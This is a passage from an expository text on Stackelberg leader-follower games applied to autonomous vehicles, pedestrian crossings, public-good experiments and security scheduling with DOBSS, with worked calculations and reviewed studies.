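This is still a weighted average of the two ordinary payoffs, but the weights now depend on both drivers. Suppose Car 1's altruism is 0.6. If Car 2's altruism is 0.1, Car 1 puts a weight of 0.57 on Car 2's payoff and lets it go first. If Car 2's altruism is 0.9, the weight drops to 0.13 and Car 1 goes first, because Car 2's driver mostly values Car 1's payoff.

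In the two-car game, Car 1 prefers to let Car 2 go first when $\alpha_1(2 - \alpha_2) > 1$, and Car 2 prefers to let Car 1 go first when $\alpha_2(2 - \alpha_1) > 1$. These conditions can't both hold, because adding them and rearranging gives $(1-\alpha_1)(1-\alpha_2) < 0$, which is impossible when $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are both at most 1. So the cars never get stuck with each wanting the other to go first.

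Car 1 defers in a region of the square with area

$$\int_0^1 \left(1 - \frac{1}{2-a}\right) da = 1 - \ln 2 \approx 0.307$$

Car 2 defers in a region of the same size, and the two regions don't overlap. In the rest of the square both cars want to go first, so the Area of Conflict is $1 - 2(1 - \ln 2) = 2\ln 2 - 1$, or about 0.386.

Geary and colleagues compare this with two older models. Pure altruism adds a fraction of the other car's payoff to a car's own payoff, which keeps its full weight. In the two-car game, this never makes a car prefer to go second, so the Area of Conflict remains 1. Social Value Orientation, a measure from psychology, uses an angle to express the balance between self-interest and concern for others. Its Area of Conflict is 0.5, the same as for ordinary altruism. Augmented altruism has the smallest area of these models as long as neither car has more than about three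 times as much to gain as the other.

### Which face-offs remain

The figure is lower only because there are no longer cases in which both cars want to defer. Cases in which both want to go first rise from 25% to 38.6% of the square. The change can therefore make things better or worse, depending on how the cars misjudge their roles.

We assume that altruism is spread evenly over the square and score the results with the two-car payoffs. If both drivers think they are the leader, the average payoff per car is −2.5 under altruism and −3.56 under augmented altruism, where more pairs crash. If both think they are the follower, the average is −2.5 under altruism and −0.08 under augmented altruism.

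Ordinary altruism does badly in the second case because very polite drivers can still crash. If each expects the other to lead and give way, both go. Augmented altruism prevents this, so at worst two followers both stand still. It therefore suits cars that act as followers when in doubt, as Li and colleagues' cars do, but is dangerous for cars that assume they lead.

### Identical drivers

None of these models helps two identical drivers in a symmetric game. Both cars have the same payoffs and the same altruism, so each would make the same choice as leader, whether that is to go first or to let the other car through. Either way, the equilibrium depends on who leads. The two cars could only agree on an outcome that treats them both the same, which means both going or both yielding, and neither is an equilibrium.

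Under augmented altruism, two cars that both have altruism $a$ each put a weight of $a/(1+a)$ on the other's payoff. That weight is below 1/2 for every $a$ below 1, so even two drivers with altruism 0.9 both want to go first, just as two egoists do.

Geary and Gouk saw this effect in their own simulation, which gave each car one of five altruism values, from 0 to 0.99, and tested all 25 combinations. Altruism and Social Value Orientation each left 13 combinations in conflict, and augmented altruism left 9. The inequalities above also predict 13 conflicts for altruism and 9 for augmented altruism. In five of those nine predicted conflicts, both cars have the same altruism value.

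The benefit therefore depends on drivers being different. Under ordinary altruism, if a share $s$ of drivers has an altruism level above 1/2, two drivers drawn at random clash with probability $s^2 + (1-s)^2$, which is at least 1/2. Augmented altruism can do better because it effectively ranks drivers, and the less altruistic one goes first if the gap between them is large enough. With four equally common altruism levels of 0, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.9, only drivers with the same level would clash, in a quarter of encounters.

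A manufacturer that gave all its cars the same altruism setting would get no benefit from it when two of them met with equal stakes. The shared setting could still work if one car had more at stake. When both cars have an altruism of 0.5, the one with more to gain goes first and the other yields.

The models also require each car to know both cars' payoffs and altruism values, which is demanding for strangers who meet on a road for a few seconds. Geary and colleagues assume this knowledge and leave its estimation to other work.

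### Asking people to drive politely

Geary and colleagues then examined whether people drive as their models describe. Eleven participants steered a simulated car with a keyboard, producing more than 1,400 trajectories. The cars started side by side at 5 metres per second on a 100-metre stretch of road. The participants changed lanes in one experiment and kept their lane in the other.

Before each run, the experimenters told participants to drive either "as if in a rush" or "considerately". The automated car was either aggressive or passive, and the participants didn't know which. When they drove considerately, they consistently let the automated car go ahead. When they were in a rush, they ended up in front if the automated car was passive, and the two cars crashed if it was aggressive.

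Geary and colleagues conclude that altruism models describe human driving better than a conventional Stackelberg game. The evidence is weak because the participants were following instructions. The experiment shows that people can drive selfishly or politely on request, but not how altruistic they are without instructions. A conventional model in which hurried drivers take the lead and considerate drivers follow would predict much the same results. The experiment also couldn't produce a standstill between two polite drivers, because the automated car changed its behaviour only if the participant moved ahead of it.

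A second experiment tested whether people take the other driver's character into account. Participants changed lanes four times. Each time, Geary and colleagues told them that the automated car would be more aggressive, less aggressive, more passive or less passive than they had been. In fact, it used the same passive program throughout. Participants who expected a more aggressive car consistently merged behind it, and those who expected a less aggressive one merged ahead.

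This contradicts models in which a driver considers only their own altruism, and it fits augmented altruism. But it also fits a simpler explanation without altruism, in which a selfish driver does best to yield if they expect the other car to keep going, and to go if they expect it to yield. With 11 participants who each saw each message once, the experiment shows that expectations about the other car matter, but not which model of those expectations is right.

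### Agreeing on an order

The other way to avoid role conflict is to settle the roles before anyone moves. Two cars with radios could do this by exchanging messages, or a central computer could assign an order to every vehicle at a junction. Li and colleagues point out that such schemes need most vehicles to be automated and connected, which they didn't expect in the near or medium term. Hang and colleagues add that central control requires cars to follow the schedule instead of making their own decisions.

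Choosing the order gets harder with more cars. Two cars can pass in only two orders, but eight can pass in 40,320 and ten in more than 3.6 million. The order can also make a large difference to waiting time. If three vehicles need 2, 2 and 6 seconds to clear a narrow gap, they wait 6 seconds in total when the slow one goes last and 14 when it goes first. But a computer that minimised total waiting would always send the slow vehicle last, which would give its owner a reason to ignore the schedule. A central order is therefore easiest to apply to a fleet with a single owner.

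Li and colleagues have each car consider every other car separately, which avoids searching through all the orders. The car scores each of its possible actions by the worst result it would get against any one of the others. The computation for each car then grows only in proportion to the number of cars. A car that leads in all its pairs can go first.

If four cars reach a crossroads at the same time, each has another car on its right and must follow it, so nobody goes. Each pair of neighbours has a clear leader, but the four together form a circle. Agreeing on who leads in each pair is therefore not enough to set an order for the group.

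### Inferring the role from the other car's motion

Without an agreed order, a car can try to infer the other car's role by watching it. Li and colleagues included a model of this kind in their simulations, based on how many steps ahead a driver reasons. A level-0 driver treats all other cars as stationary, which makes it aggressive. A level-1 driver plans its best response to a level-0 driver, so it is cautious. A level-2 driver responds to a level-1 driver, and so on.

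The observing car starts with a probability for each level. After each time step, it compares the other car's acceleration with what each level predicted, raises the probability of the level that came closest, and rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. It then picks the action with the highest expected payoff. If all levels predict the same acceleration, it learns nothing from that step. This can be a serious limitation, because the car may have to choose before a leader and a follower start to drive differently.

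In one of the simulations, the inference went wrong. A red car had priority over a blue car but had to wait for a green one. The blue car, which was using the inference model, saw the red car wait and concluded that the red car's driver was cautious and a follower in general, when the red car was a follower only in relation to the green car. The blue car then drove ahead even though the red car had priority. The red car waited again, so there was no collision.

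In the two-car game, going is better than yielding only if the chance that the other car will go is below 1/6 (about 16.7%), the same threshold as in the mixed equilibrium. Suppose Car 1 initially puts that chance at 50%, and that in the first half-second 70% of drivers who mean to yield brake, compared with 10% of those who mean to go. If Car 1 sees Car 2 brake, the chance that Car 2 will go falls to 12.5%, so Car 1 should go. If Car 2 doesn't brake, the chance rises to 75%, so Car 1 should yield.

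Inferring whether the other driver will yield works well if only one car does it. If both cars use the same method and both brake at first, each infers that the other is yielding, and both go. If neither brakes, both yield. People who meet in a corridor and step to the same side have the same problem. Differences in position or reaction time will usually resolve the conflict eventually, but the inference doesn't create those differences. It also assumes that the other driver has a fixed intention, when that driver may be waiting to see what the first one does.

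### Prompting the other driver

A car can also act to find out or change what the other driver will do. Geary and colleagues describe an earlier planner by Sadigh and colleagues, which lets an automated car choose movements that show whether the driver in the next lane will slow down.

Such a probe can be valuable. In the two-car game, if Car 1 thinks there is a 50% chance that Car 2 will go, its best choice is to yield, for an average payoff of −0.5. If it could first edge forward safely and learn what Car 2 will do, it would go half the time and yield half the time, raising its average payoff to 0.5.

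The calculation assumes that Car 2's driver reacts honestly. But a driver who would otherwise yield does better by holding their speed if they know that Car 1 is only probing and will back off if nobody yields, because they then get 1 instead of 0. The probe is safe because Car 1 can back off, but this also means it isn't a commitment.

Li and colleagues use probes to break deadlocks. When all the cars at a junction have stopped and none plans to move, each one edges forward with some probability, so chance breaks the tie even between identical drivers. In a test where eight cars arrived at once, all stopped, then one edged forward. That made it the leader in all its pairs, and the others followed in clockwise order.

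The drawback is that two cars may move at the same time, because each checks only that its own movement would be safe if the others stayed where they were. Li and colleagues found that most of the collisions in their simulations happened this way.

Lower probabilities reduce this risk but make the cars wait longer. Suppose two stopped cars each edge forward with probability *p* in every time step:

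| Chance of moving per step | Average wait until someone moves | Chance that both move when the deadlock breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 steps | 5% |
| 25% | 2.3 steps | 14% |
| 50% | 1.3 steps | 33% |

If four cars each have a 10% chance of moving, two or more move together in 15% of the cases where the deadlock breaks. Li and colleagues' model leaves out the eye contact and gestures that human drivers use in this situation.

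Geary and colleagues' second experiment suggests that a car may be able to influence whether people lead or follow without moving. The participants merged ahead of a passive car or behind it depending only on what they had been told about it. People might therefore follow a car if a sign marked it as assertive. However, the participants had only one run with each description, so they had little chance to notice that the car never changed. On a real road, drivers who found that "assertive" cars always gave way would learn to go first.

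## Evidence on whether real interactions have a leader

The driving models above were tested mostly in simulations, where the order of play is an assumption. Recordings of real traffic can show how often one driver acts before the other, but they omit much of what a leader-follower model assumes.

In *Choose Your Game Wisely*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) examined 11,879 encounters between two vehicles in six widely used datasets. (This is not the group that wrote the priority rules for junctions.) Three of the datasets, highD, inD and rounD, contain drone recordings of German motorways, junctions and roundabouts. The others are INTERACTION, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and nuPlan.

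### How to tell who changed first

Li, Nie and colleagues kept a pair of vehicles if both would soon need the same stretch of road and at least one changed its speed by clearly more than it usually did. Merging or crossing vehicles also had to reach the shared space within a second of each other.

For each vehicle they worked out a reference speed, which allows for the bends and stop lines on its route. Let $r(t)$ be the observed speed minus the reference speed. A change begins at the first moment from which the gap stays above 0.3 metres per second, about 1 km/h, for at least 400 milliseconds:

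$$t^{\text{onset}} = \inf\{\, t : |r(t')| > 0.3 \text{ for all } t' \in [t,\ t + 0.4) \,\}$$

An event is concurrent if all the changes in the two vehicles fall within 400 milliseconds of each other, and sequential if they don't. It is one-sided if only one vehicle changes. The ranges below run from the lowest dataset to the highest:

| Type of encounter | Events | Concurrent | Sequential | One-sided | Order stable, if sequential |
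|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following in one lane | 6,313 | 45–52% | 41–55% | 0–7% | 80–100% |
| Merging | 3,296 | 44–59% | 34–48% | 1–9% | 81–97% |
| Crossing or opposing paths | 2,270 | 34–55% | 34–53% | 3–13% | 83–96% |

Weighted by the number of events, about 50% of interactions were concurrent, 43% sequential and 7% one-sided. The highest sequential share, 55%, comes from only a dozen following events in inD. The next highest, 53%, is much more reliable because it comes from 906 crossing events at the roundabouts in rounD.

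Li, Nie and colleagues conclude that simultaneous and leader-follower models each describe only part of traffic. Encounters with crossing paths were concurrent in 34% of cases in the rounD dataset and 55% in nuPlan, so the type of encounter alone doesn't determine which model to use.

### Acting first is not the same as leading

In the two-car game, the leader commits to Go and the follower yields. If the leader was already moving, it may go by holding its speed, so its speed record shows no change. The follower brakes, and the method records it as the only vehicle, or the first, to change speed. The order in which the vehicles change speed can therefore be the reverse of the order in which they commit.

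A driver who brakes gently also takes longer to cross the 0.3 threshold. Suppose two drivers start to brake at the same instant, one at 0.5 metres per second squared and the other at 3. The gentler braker crosses the threshold after 0.6 seconds and the harder braker after 0.1, so the event counts as sequential, with the harder braker first.

Even drivers who ignore each other would usually change speed one after the other. If each changes speed at a random moment in a 2.5-second encounter, a typical length in these data, the two changes fall within 400 milliseconds of each other, and so count as concurrent, 29% of the time. The concurrent share would be 15% with a tolerance of 200 milliseconds and 54% with 800. The observed share is about 50%, well above 29%, so the changes are probably connected, but both drivers could be responding to something else, such as a truck braking ahead of them.

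Concurrent events seem easier to interpret than sequential ones. If two drivers change speed within 400 milliseconds of each other, neither has had much time to see what the other did, so a simultaneous model is a sensible starting point unless an indicator or the cars' positions had already settled who would lead. A sequential event shows only that the second driver had time to look. A Stackelberg leader must also consider the follower's response when choosing. In more than half of the events, one car is following another in the same lane, and the driver in front may slow down to read a sign without considering the car behind.

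The order is stable in most sequential events, which supports planners that keep the same leader for a few seconds. But the method counts an order as stable if it reverses at most once, and the median event lasts 2.2 to 3.5 seconds, which leaves little time for two reversals. Even so, the order alternated in 17% to 20% of sequential events in the Waymo data, so a planner that fixed the roles at the start would fairly often be using outdated roles before the encounter ended.

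### How often the second driver responds

To test whether one vehicle's first change drew a response, Li, Nie and colleagues looked for a new, sustained change in the other vehicle within two seconds. They found one in about 41% of the pairs they could assess, ranging from 27% in Waymo to 48% in highD. They take this as evidence that going first often produces no measurable response.

The figure is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because the assessable pairs exclude those in which the other vehicle did nothing. The 59% that did not respond were vehicles already changing speed, not vehicles that ignored the first one.

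The method also seems to test each pair in both directions. If Car 1 slows down and Car 2 responds, only Car 2 counts as responding, because Car 1 was "already changing" when Car 2 acted. That is one response in two tests, so the share of responses could hardly rise much above half even if every first move got a response.

A response can also be a change in either direction, so a driver who speeds up to close the gap counts the same as one who brakes to open it. The 41% therefore does not estimate the chance that a follower yields. A leader in the two-car game needs that chance to be above 10/11.

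About 64% of the responses came within 400 milliseconds, the tolerance for classing events as concurrent. People usually need longer than that to see a car slow down and press their own brake. Some of these drivers had probably anticipated the change or reacted to something else. Others may have seen brake lights before the first car's speed had changed enough to register. Some events classed as concurrent may therefore have a leader and a quick follower.

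A planner that relies on the other driver responding to it would need to check during each encounter whether that driver is doing so, because the order of the speed changes doesn't show this. Li, Nie and colleagues say that their evidence doesn't establish what the drivers knew, what they wanted or how they decided.

### Choosing at once, again and again

A model can also start without a leader and let one emerge. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) proposes such a model, called sequential chicken, for a self-driving car that meets another vehicle or a pedestrian where no sign gives either priority. The two approach the same point along a line of squares. Each turn, both choose at the same time whether to advance one square or two, then see each other's position. They can slow down but not stop or swerve.

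A trial of automated minibuses in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece, shows why a car might need such a model. The buses stopped for every obstacle. *Game Theory For Self-Driving Cars* (Camara and Fox, 2020) reports that people learned this within days and began to step out in front of the buses on purpose, usually for fun. Millard-Ball predicted this behavior for cars that always stop.

A simplified version with the two-car payoffs shows how sequential chicken works. If both slow down or both keep going, they face the same choice one turn later, and if that happens on the last turn they crash. (The time that two slow cars lose is left out.) Suppose that reaching the next turn undecided is worth −*a* to each car. Each then yields now with probability

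$$y = \frac{a}{1 + 2a}$$

and the present turn is worth −*ay*. Working backwards from the crash, where *a* = 10, gives these probabilities for the last six turns:

| Turns left | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that each car yields | 5% | 18% | 32% | 41% | 45% | 48% |

The cars rarely yield when they are far apart and yield almost half the time at the end of the approach. About 4.8% of encounters end in a crash, and longer approaches don't help, because the crash rate settles at 1/21 as the number of turns grows. At that rate, losses from crashes cancel the gain from going first, so each car averages 0, no more than if it had given way. If each car loses *K* in a crash instead of 10, the limit is 1/(1 + 2*K*), so a loss of 1,000 leaves about one crash in 2,000 encounters.

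Fox and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their full model. If position is the only signal of intent, the best strategies for both sides include some chance of a collision. A known leader would remove that chance in the two-car game. In sequential chicken, a leader appears only when one side slows down and the other doesn't. From then on, the side that didn't slow down goes at full speed and passes first.

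Speed records of such an encounter could show one car slowing first and the order never reversing. So the stable orders in the traffic data fit a model of repeated simultaneous choices as well as they fit a Stackelberg game.

Treating the choice as simultaneous makes sense only if the step is short enough and the squares aren't too small. If both sides knew each other's positions exactly, one would nearly always be slightly closer and could go first. The choice is simultaneous because people can't judge such small differences.

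### From a board game to a real vehicle

*Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018) first tested sequential chicken on people as a board game. Eight pairs of players started ten squares from a crossing. Each turn, both players secretly picked a card marked 1 or 2, then revealed their cards and moved at the same time. In three games, they were told to cross quickly without colliding. In three others, the first to cross won two chocolates and the second won one, but neither won any if they collided.

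The players seemed to value saving time more than avoiding a crash, and they collided more often when they played for chocolates. The player who crossed second gave up one chocolate by yielding and would have lost only one by crashing, so *K* is 1. By the simplified calculation above, ideal players would then crash in a third of their games, so the players were not necessarily reckless.

In later studies, people played the game by walking, and then in virtual reality. In the walking version, 11% of participants deviated from their best strategy, and saving time again seemed to matter more to them than avoiding a collision. Camara and Fox attributed this to how safe the experiment was. In virtual reality, people were more cautious and often let the car go first. They also preferred a car that made its decision quickly.

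*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) reports the first test with a physical vehicle. It asked 27 people to cross 20 times each in front of a small self-driving car with a passenger who could cut its power. For safety, the car moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the pedestrians had to place one foot on every tile, which slowed them to match. Every half-second, the car chose between full and half speed using the model's probabilities.

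Of 5,773 recorded moments, 572 were contested, meaning the pedestrian and the car would have reached the crossing point at about the same time. The experimenter moved the car's starting point after each crossing to produce such moments, so their frequency doesn't show how common close calls are on a street. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the contested cases. Their chance of yielding rose as they came closer, and between four metres and one metre it matched the model's predictions well. Within one metre, nearly all of them yielded, whereas the model predicted yielding about half the time.

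In the best fit, a crash was as bad as losing three seconds, although the car was programmed to treat it as equivalent to losing 100. Soni and Fox suggest that the pedestrians trusted the passenger to stop the car, or that the "crash" they were avoiding was an uncomfortable near miss. The passenger did stop the car three times, and the pedestrians said afterwards that they had been testing him.

The theory itself suggests another explanation. In a mixed equilibrium, the probability that a player chooses each action depends on the other player's payoffs, because it has to keep the other player indifferent between their options. If a collision would be worse for one side than the other, a pedestrian's chance of yielding reflects how much the pedestrian thinks the car would lose in a collision. Three seconds is not an unreasonable guess for a slow vehicle carrying someone whose job is to stop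 it.

Soni and Fox fitted the sequential chicken model to crossings by adjusting one parameter, but they did not fit a leader-follower model to the same crossings. The survey *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) lists a Stackelberg model of encounters between pedestrians and cars, in which the pedestrian can continue, slow down or step aside and the car can continue or slow down. A good fit for one model is not evidence against the other until the two are compared on the same data.

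### When the experimenter names the leader

Experimenters can remove the doubt about who leads by assigning the roles. Huck, Müller and Normann (2001) did this in *Stackelberg beats Cournot*, where some pairs of firms chose their outputs simultaneously and others in a fixed order. The experimenters either kept the pairs together or reshuffled them. The payoffs were the same as in the commit-or-wait experiment described earlier.

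The theory predicted behavior well when players chose simultaneously. Reshuffled pairs settled at the equilibrium, and fixed pairs held output down somewhat to raise their profits. The predictions were less accurate when one player led because, as in the commit-or-wait experiment, followers often punished leaders who tried to exploit the first move. Leaders would have earned much more by producing less than the theoretically optimal output, so being assigned the lead is not enough for a player to profit from it.

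Huck, Müller and Normann attribute the resistance to a dislike of earning less than the other player. Even a slight dislike can remove the leader's advantage. In Stackelberg's two-firm example from the first section, the leader produces 6 and earns 18. If the follower treats each unit of profit by which the leader out-earns it as a loss of one seventh of a unit, it responds to 6 with 3.375 instead of 3. This lowers the follower's profit by 0.14 and the leader's by 2.25. The most the leader can then earn at any output is 16, the same as when the firms move simultaneously. If the follower minds the gap any more than that, the leader does best to produce 4, its output in the simultaneous game.

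The punishment costs the follower little because its profit barely changes near its best output, while each extra unit it produces lowers the price on everything the leader sells.

### Leaders who give too little

A leader can also take too large a share of the gains by contributing too little. In a public-good game, each player decides how much to pay towards something that benefits everyone. Suppose one player would pay for 10 units if alone and another would pay for 8. If they choose simultaneously, the first pays for 10 and the second pays nothing. If the first player leads, it can pay nothing and leave the second to buy 8. The leader then has 2 fewer units but saves the price of 10. Hal Varian showed in 1994 that, for reasons like this, total provision should be no higher with a leader than with simultaneous choice.

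*Simultaneous and Sequential Provision under Endowment Heterogeneity* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Kobe University designed to test this prediction when players have unequal means. The experimenters divide a fixed total among three players in different ways. Either all three contribute at once, or the richest contributes first and the other two respond simultaneously. Most earlier studies of unequal groups used only simultaneous choice.

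The earlier experiments that Zhao and colleagues review partly support Varian. In a two-person game, Gächter and colleagues (2010) found that having a leader didn't raise total contributions. But the leaders rarely got the advantage that Varian's theory predicts, which depends on followers making up for a leader's low contribution. Followers responded to low contributions by cutting their own, and they didn't reward generous leaders to the same extent.

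Having a leader helped more when players needed to coordinate. Normann and Rau (2015) studied pairs of people whose combined contributions had to reach a threshold before either benefited. Pairs reached the threshold more often and earned more when one person moved first, even though the second often punished a leader who gave less than half of the threshold. As with the two cars, moving in order means the players don't have to guess what each other will do.

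Having a leader also helped when the leader knew more than the follower. Potters and colleagues (2007) told every leader what a contribution would return, but told some followers only that the return was equally likely to be 0, 0.75 or 1.5. Suppose each unit contributed gives both players that return. Without more information, a follower expects 0.75 per unit and keeps the money. But if leaders contribute except when the return is 0, a follower who sees a contribution expects 1.125 on average, and so contributes too. The leader then gains by contributing even at 0.75, because a follower who copies brings the leader's return to 1.5. Contributions were significantly higher with a leader when only the leader knew the return, but not when followers knew it too.

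In groups of four, the leader mostly set an example. Güth and colleagues (2007) found a marginally significant rise in contributions when groups had a leader, and a larger rise when the leader could also exclude members. Followers gave more when the leader gave more, but they gave less than the leader and earned more. Levati and colleagues (2007) gave two of the four players more money than the others. A leader raised contributions significantly only when everyone knew how much money each player had.

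Followers in these experiments could punish a greedy leader by giving up a small sum. In the two-car game, however, a follower who refuses to yield loses 10 to make the leader lose 11, and few drivers would accept that. Drivers are more likely to resist in ways that hurt them less, such as closing a gap before the other car starts to move into it.

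## What the leader does not know about the follower

In most of those experiments, both players knew the payoffs. A driver who pulls out in front of a stranger doesn't know the stranger's payoffs, and the stranger may be unwilling to yield. Or the stranger may be willing to yield but unable to, because they haven't seen the car or are too close to stop. The leader may also know something the follower doesn't, and can reveal it by moving.

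### One plan for several types of follower

A type is a player's private characteristics, which fix its payoffs. In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the leader doesn't know the follower's type θ, but it knows the probability *p*(θ) of meeting each one. It commits to a single plan *x*, and each type gives its own best response $b_\theta(x)$. The leader solves

$$\max_{x} \; \sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\, u_L\big(x,\, b_\theta(x)\big)$$

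Suppose a share *q* of drivers never yield, because they would rather crash than give way, and the rest have the usual two-car payoffs. As with the follower who sometimes fails to respond, going is worth 1 − 11*q* to Car 1 on average. Yielding is worth 0, because both types of driver go when Car 1 yields. Going is therefore better only if *q* is below 1/11, or about 9%. A random plan doesn't help in this game, because for every *q* either going or yielding with certainty is at least as good.

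If a crash costs *K* instead of 10, the threshold is 1/(1 + *K*). The last column below shows how many drivers in a row Car 1 must see yield before it can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the share of stubborn drivers is below the threshold:

| Cost of a crash | Going pays if *q* is below | Drivers in a row who must yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 32 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 302 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 2,998 |

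An error in *q* matters only if it puts the leader on the wrong side of the threshold. If Car 1 thinks that 8% of drivers are stubborn and the true figure is 12%, it goes and loses an average of 0.32 per encounter. If it makes the opposite mistake, it waits and gives up an average of 0.12. When a crash has a payoff of −100, each percentage point of *q* changes the value of going by 1.01, slightly more than the entire gain from going first.

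Car 1 can't learn *q* by waiting, because both types of follower go when Car 1 yields. Car 1 has to go, or at least start to, before it can tell the two types apart.

### Why many types make the problem hard

With more options, the leader's best plan can jump when the mix of types changes slightly. In the earlier airport example, an unguarded Terminal A is worth 3 to the attacker and an unguarded Terminal B is worth 1. If a share *s* of attackers have these values reversed, the best plan guards A three quarters of the time when *s* is below 60%, but only one quarter of the time when *s* is above 60%. An agency that estimates *s* at 58% when it is really 62% will guard the wrong terminal most of the time.

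The leader solves one linear program for each possible reply when there is only one type of follower. With several types, it needs one for every combination of replies, such as "the first type attacks A and the second attacks B". Two types and two targets give four combinations, while ten types and five targets give almost ten million.

The standard way to reduce a game with many follower types to an ordinary game is the Harsanyi transformation. It replaces the types with one follower, each of whose options specifies what every type would do. The leader's options stay the same, but the payoff table needs a column for every combination of the types' choices. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2006 that finding the leader's best plan against several types is NP-hard, so a method that was fast on every large case would also lead to fast methods for many other problems that have no known fast method.

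### How DOBSS solves it

Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, introduced DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver), a method that avoids writing out the big table. It is the core of the ARMOR system at Los Angeles airport. DOBSS relies on the types not affecting each other. The leader meets only one of them, so its average payoff is a weighted sum of its payoffs against each type alone.

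Let $x_i$ be the probability that the leader picks option *i*. For each type θ and reply *j*, let $d^\theta_j$ be 1 if that type gives that reply and 0 if it doesn't, with exactly one reply per type. Let $a^\theta$ be the highest payoff the type can get. DOBSS requires, for every type and reply,

$$0 \;\le\; a^\theta - \sum_i x_i\, u^\theta_F(i, j) \;\le\; (1 - d^\theta_j)\, M$$

where *M* is a very large number. The left-hand inequality makes $a^\theta$ at least as large as the payoff from any reply. If $d^\theta_j = 1$, the right-hand side is 0, so the chosen reply must give exactly $a^\theta$ and is therefore a best response. If $d^\theta_j = 0$, the right-hand side is so large that it rules nothing out.

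The leader's average payoff still contains products of unknowns, $x_i d^\theta_j$. DOBSS replaces each product with a new unknown, $z^\theta_{ij}$, and adds constraints that make the leader's plan the same against every type. The payoff and constraints are then weighted sums of unknowns, some of which must be 0 or 1, so the problem is a mixed-integer linear program, which standard software can solve. The software fixes some of the 0-or-1 unknowns, calculates the highest payoff still possible, and rejects those values if it has already found a higher payoff.

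In the worst case, the software still has to go through every combination, as expected for an NP-hard problem. But each step is small, and the software can usually skip most combinations.

Paruchuri and colleagues tested DOBSS on random games in which a guard patrols two houses and a robber picks one to rob. They compared it with solving a linear program for every combination, and with a method for finding the best Nash equilibrium. With two houses and 14 types of robber, the older methods took about 1,000 seconds and DOBSS took less than 0.1 seconds. With four houses, the older methods could handle only five types within the half-hour limit, while DOBSS handled 14 within 400 seconds.

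ASAP, an alternative algorithm, limits how finely the leader can divide probability among its options. It took 62% longer than DOBSS on average in games with five to seven houses, and it wrongly classified about a fifth of the seven-house games as having no solution.

DOBSS finds the best plan for whatever probabilities the leader assigns to the follower types. It does not check those probabilities, so it would not have revealed any error in the agency's estimate of 58% for *s*.

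### A follower who can't see or can't stop

A follower who misses the leader's move replies the same way whatever the leader does, so it can be treated as a separate type of follower. Suppose 5% of drivers are stubborn, and 5% of the others aren't looking and drive on. Car 2 then yields in 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, of encounters, which is just below the 10/11 (about 90.9%) that Car 1 needs. With only one of these problems, Car 2 would yield 95% of the time and Car 1 should go, but with both, Car 1 should not.

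A horn or an early indicator can alert a driver who isn't looking, but it doesn't help with one who has seen the car and won't give way. Neither signal helps if the driver is too close to stop. A driver who is travelling at 15 metres per second, takes one second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 34 metres to stop. If Car 1 pulls out 30 metres ahead, that driver can't stop in time, even if willing to give way.

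A follower who sees the leader's move imperfectly may also trust its expectations more than what it observes. This is how slight noise removed the leader's advantage in Bagwell's example.

Engineers also study leaders and followers who can't observe each other's past actions. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Private inputs for leader-follower game with feedback Stackelberg strategy*, give each side a way to estimate what it can't see. Over time, the costs approach those of the best strategy available when the state of the system is known. This is encouraging for machines that interact long enough, but a merge in traffic lasts only a few seconds, which may be too short.

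### Does it help to know the other driver's attitude?

Cars could partly close this information gap by sharing their drivers' attitudes. Liu, Masoud and Zhu, in *Impact of Sharing Driving Attitude Information*, simulated a lane change to test this. The car changing lanes is the leader, and the car behind the gap in the other lane is the follower. Each driver has an aggressiveness score from −3 to 3. More aggressive drivers care more about keeping their place in traffic and want a smaller safety gap, which ranges from three seconds for the most cautious driver to one second for the most aggressive. Both cars recompute their plans every 0.7 seconds from data that are 0.7 seconds old.

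Liu and colleagues compared five cases:

- **Both informed:** each car knows the other's score.
- **Leader expects aggression:** the follower knows the leader's score, but the leader assumes the follower is as aggressive as possible.
- **Leader expects caution:** the same, except that the leader assumes the follower is as cautious as possible.
- **Follower expects aggression:** the leader knows the follower's score, but the follower assumes the leader is as aggressive as possible.
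- **Follower expects caution:** the same, except that the follower assumes the leader is as cautious as possible.

They ran all 49 pairs of scores in each case. The leader started at 60 km/h and tried to move into a lane at either 40 or 80 km/h. The table gives the best and worst cases for the two cars together:

| | Slower lane: best | Slower lane: worst | Faster lane: best | Faster lane: worst |
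|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fuel use** | Leader expects aggression | Both informed | Follower expects caution | Leader expects aggression |
| **Comfort** | Leader expects aggression | Follower expects aggression | Follower expects caution | Leader expects aggression |
| **Safety (smallest gap)** | Leader expects aggression | Leader expects caution | Leader expects aggression | Leader expects caution |
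| **Completed lane changes** | Leader expects caution | Leader expects aggression | Leader expects caution | Follower expects caution |

Full knowledge on both sides is never the best case. The safest leader is the one that assumes the worst about the follower, mainly because it rarely changes lanes. This is like setting *q* to 1 in the two-car game and always yielding. A leader that expects a cautious follower sets *q* to 0, so it completes the most lane changes and leaves the smallest gaps.

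These results don't show that knowledge does harm. Each car was maximising its own mix of space, safety and smoothness, not the measures in the table, so a better-informed car could do better on that mix and still burn more fuel. In the slower-lane scenario, only the case where the leader expects aggression differed significantly from the others, so "both informed" could have come last on fuel by chance. The simulation also gives all 49 pairs equal weight, although the most extreme drivers are probably rare on real roads.

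Liu and colleagues also worked out the leader's best choice by hand, leaving out the safety limits. The follower's exact score affects whether the leader should change lanes if the follower is cautious, but not if it is aggressive enough. A leader may therefore get much of the benefit of knowing the score from knowing roughly whether the follower is aggressive or cautious.

### When the leader's move gives away what it knows

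Sometimes the leader knows more than the follower. A firm that has studied its market may know how strong demand is when its rival doesn't. But the rival can see how much the firm produces and infer demand from that, which can weaken the firm's advantage.

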